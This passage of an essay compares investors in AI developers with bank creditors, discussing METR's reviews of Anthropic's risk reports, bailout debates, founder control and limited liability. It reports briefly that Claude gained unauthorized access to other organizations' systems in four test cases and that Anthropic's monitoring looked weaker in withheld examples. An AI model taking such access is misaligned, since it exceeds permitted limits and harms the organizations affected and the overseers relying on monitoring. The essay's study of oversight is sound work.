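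METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

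They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than it did in the published evidence. An investor who had read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers saw less of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed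 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Fuller disclosure would help investors only to a limited extent. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Bank examiners also knew things that took months to show up in bond prices, but they could compare a doubtful loan with many earlier loans that had gone bad, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

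Developers can also miss problems in their own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked one of them. Staff found it while gathering material for METR, so outside scrutiny can help developers as well as investors learn about such problems.

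### Do investors expect the state to step in?

AI developers have no insured depositors, so their investors should expect to bear the cost of a financial failure unless they expect government support. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *No Bailouts*). Such a guarantee would weaken discipline even if nobody used it, because lenders who can collect from the government have little reason to ask whether a data center will pay for itself.

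Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers: "If one fails, others will take its place." Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quotes unnamed officials who also dismissed the idea.

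OpenAI was still asking the government for other kinds of help. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) describes an October 27 letter in which the company asked the White House to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI servers and data centers. OpenAI also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American production of electrical equipment. Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, read the request as covering loan guarantees for data centers too. In a letter to the administration, she suggested that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the government and the economy so deeply that officials would have to rescue it.

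In 2026 the discussion turned to government ownership.

- In June, Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported that the government was a possible shareholder.

- In July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) followed reports that OpenAI had offered the government a stake.

- By November, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, was linking the idea to fears of a crash. A petition, The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, quotes Trump as calling such stakes "a beautiful thing".

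Opponents of an AI bailout want politicians to commit to refusing one before a crisis. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urged Democrats not to rescue the industry. The Revolving Door Project repeated the call in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the day after Anthropic's listing. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare now to resist the companies' demands.

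The bank record gives investors some reason to doubt officials who rule out rescues in calm times. Before 2008, nobody had promised to rescue the creditors of large banks, and few people thought Silicon Valley Bank was too big to fail before the government protected all its depositors. Sacks's argument is reasonable when one developer fails and its rivals are healthy. It is weaker if several run short of money at once, which could happen because they share suppliers and investors. Albergotti expects the staff of a failed technology company to do useful work at other firms. But he also reports the view of Shakeel Hashim, a technology journalist, that public money is the natural endpoint if leaders regard a race with China as existential.

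A government stake in an AI developer would give officials another reason to keep the company alive, though it would not oblige the state to cover the company's debts. Sironi found that debt spreads at European banks that governments owned or guaranteed did not respond to risk. Lenders to a partly state-owned developer might also stop responding to its risk. Its shareholders would have less reason to do so, because bank rescues protected creditors more reliably than shareholders.

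### Selling shares does not take money out

Depositors who left Silicon Valley Bank took cash out of it, whereas an Anthropic shareholder can only sell to another investor. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) estimates that the company had raised about $117 billion after fees and notes that trading after the listing did not change this amount. If Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon were spread evenly over time, they would come to about $28 billion a year, so this money alone could cover them for roughly four years.

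With a low share price, Anthropic would still have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount again, and staff paid in shares might leave. But it can ignore investors' worries for longer than a bank that has to renew its borrowing every night. OpenAI may have less freedom because it lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Warren's letter. A company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, which gives investors a chance to set terms each time.

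Anthropic's partners have more direct power over it than ordinary shareholders do, because a partner that withheld money, computing power or customers could slow the company much faster than a falling share price would. Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that remained after it bought shares in November. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to help finance it and has bought about $1 billion of stock. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

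Google and Amazon would hurt themselves by doing so, because Anthropic is a large customer and they own shares in it. Their motives would also be hard to judge. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Google could slow Claude's development because it thought Claude was dangerous or because it wanted to sell more Gemini.

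### Would managers have to listen?

Anthropic's investors cannot outvote its founders. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote. Thoelcke's *What You'll Actually Own If You Buy Into the Anthropic IPO* (2026) explains that public shares have a capped vote and that a trust picks the board. A company set up by the seven founders holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the voting power according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The founders own only 12.6% of the equity, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

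A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) shows that the foundation also has a very large financial stake in the company.

Weak outside shareholders may be an advantage, because Laeven and Levine found that banks took more risk where shareholders had more power over managers. Founders who can ignore the market are free to be more cautious than investors would like, but also less cautious. In the early 1980s, US banks whose managers owned much of the stock took more risk than others. The same incentive could affect Anthropic's founders, who held shares worth about $139 billion at the listing price.

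Anthropic's record so far can support either view. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Calvin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei lists safety measures that cost the company money, including strict limits on biological information, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz accepts that the safety measures were costly but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Anthropic's managers evidently have room to give up some profit, but that is not evidence that investors pushed them to.

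### Harm that investors do not pay for

A bank's creditors charge only for their own losses, but the spread they charge can still help the public. Creditors lose money when the bank cannot pay, which is also when its failure starts to hurt borrowers and other banks. A rising spread is therefore a sign that both kinds of harm are more likely.

In AI, either of these two events can happen without the other. A developer could go bankrupt because too few customers pay for its models, and hurt hardly anyone except its investors, staff and suppliers. Or one of its models could help criminals do enormous damage while the company stays solvent. Investors who are good at predicting bankruptcy may not be good at predicting such damage, and may have little reason to learn.

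Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion. Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so they bear at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Other people bear at least $45 billion. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, for projects of different value to the company, assuming a disaster wipes out its shareholders and nobody else benefits from the project.

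| Expected gain to the company before any harm | Shareholders' net gain | Other people's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −45 | −47 |
| 20 | +15 | −45 | −30 |
| 60 | +55 | −45 | +10 |

Shareholders with perfect information would approve the project in the middle row, although it costs society far more than it earns. Better disclosure would not change their decision, because the harm falls on people who can claim no more than the company's assets.

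The danger would hardly affect the share price either. If investors priced it correctly, the shares would be only 1% cheaper. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic's shares traded near $83 and closed at $88.91, about 7% higher. If a catastrophe were bad enough to close the markets, investors could not profit from having predicted it, so prices would not reflect the risk.

Two things narrow the gap between investors' losses and everyone else's. Shareholders have more to lose when a developer is more valuable, so if it were worth $1.5 trillion, they could bear up to $15 billion of the same $50 billion. Investors also own other things that a disaster would damage. If a tenth of the harm fell on those holdings, shareholders' expected loss would rise by $5 billion. Amazon and Google, for example, have other businesses that depend on a healthy economy. But an investor who pays to make a developer safer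 shares the benefit with everybody, so each investor has a reason to leave the work to others.

### Why AI investors might do better than bank creditors

AI developers cannot replace nervous lenders with insured depositors the way banks did. They also have far less debt than banks relative to their value, so their shareholders, rather than their lenders, bear most of the loss from a bad commercial bet.

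Shareholders also have a reason to avoid failure. Most of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation must come from expected future profits, which shareholders would lose if the company failed, just as a bank's shareholders would lose its franchise value.

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest owners, build competing models and run the computers that Anthropic uses, so they can probably judge its risks better than a start-up's treasurer could judge a bank's bond portfolio. Together they hold 28% of the shares, which gives them a reason to monitor those risks.

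An AI developer may also lose business over its mistakes sooner than a bank does. Few customers left Silicon Valley Bank over its hidden losses until the week it failed. A serious accident with an AI model could drive business customers to a rival within months, and investors would see the lost revenue long before the company was near bankruptcy. One early case gives this argument little support. Anthropic disclosed its four cases of unauthorized access between July and September 2026, and investors still valued it at $1.5 trillion in November. They may have judged the incidents minor, or the shares might have sold for more without them.

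### Why they might do worse

Most of these advantages make investors more careful with their own money, so they give more reason to expect investors to stop a developer from overspending than to stop it from releasing a dangerous model, unless the danger would also drive away customers or lead to large damages in court.

High expected profits can even encourage risk-taking. If a developer's value depends on staying ahead of its rivals, a six-month delay for safety tests may cost shareholders more than a small chance of disaster. Amodei thinks Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier, so even managers who care about safety may decide against the delay.

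The best-informed owners have reasons not to warn the public. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, and that Anthropic accounted for most of the increase. A public warning from Amazon about Anthropic's models would reduce the value of its own stake.

Bank supervisors could also act on a wide spread, even if the bank's managers ignored it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is right about the difference in power. US bank supervisors must by law step in as a bank's capital falls, while an evaluator without legal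 powers can mainly inform others. Its findings could still help investors, but the investors themselves would have to put pressure on the developer.

Bank creditors also had many chances to learn from failures and rescues. Investors in AI have not yet seen a leading developer cause a disaster, so they don't know how courts, customers or governments would treat its shareholders. They may keep pricing the risk of a disaster at close to zero, as lenders to the largest banks did until the summer of 2007.
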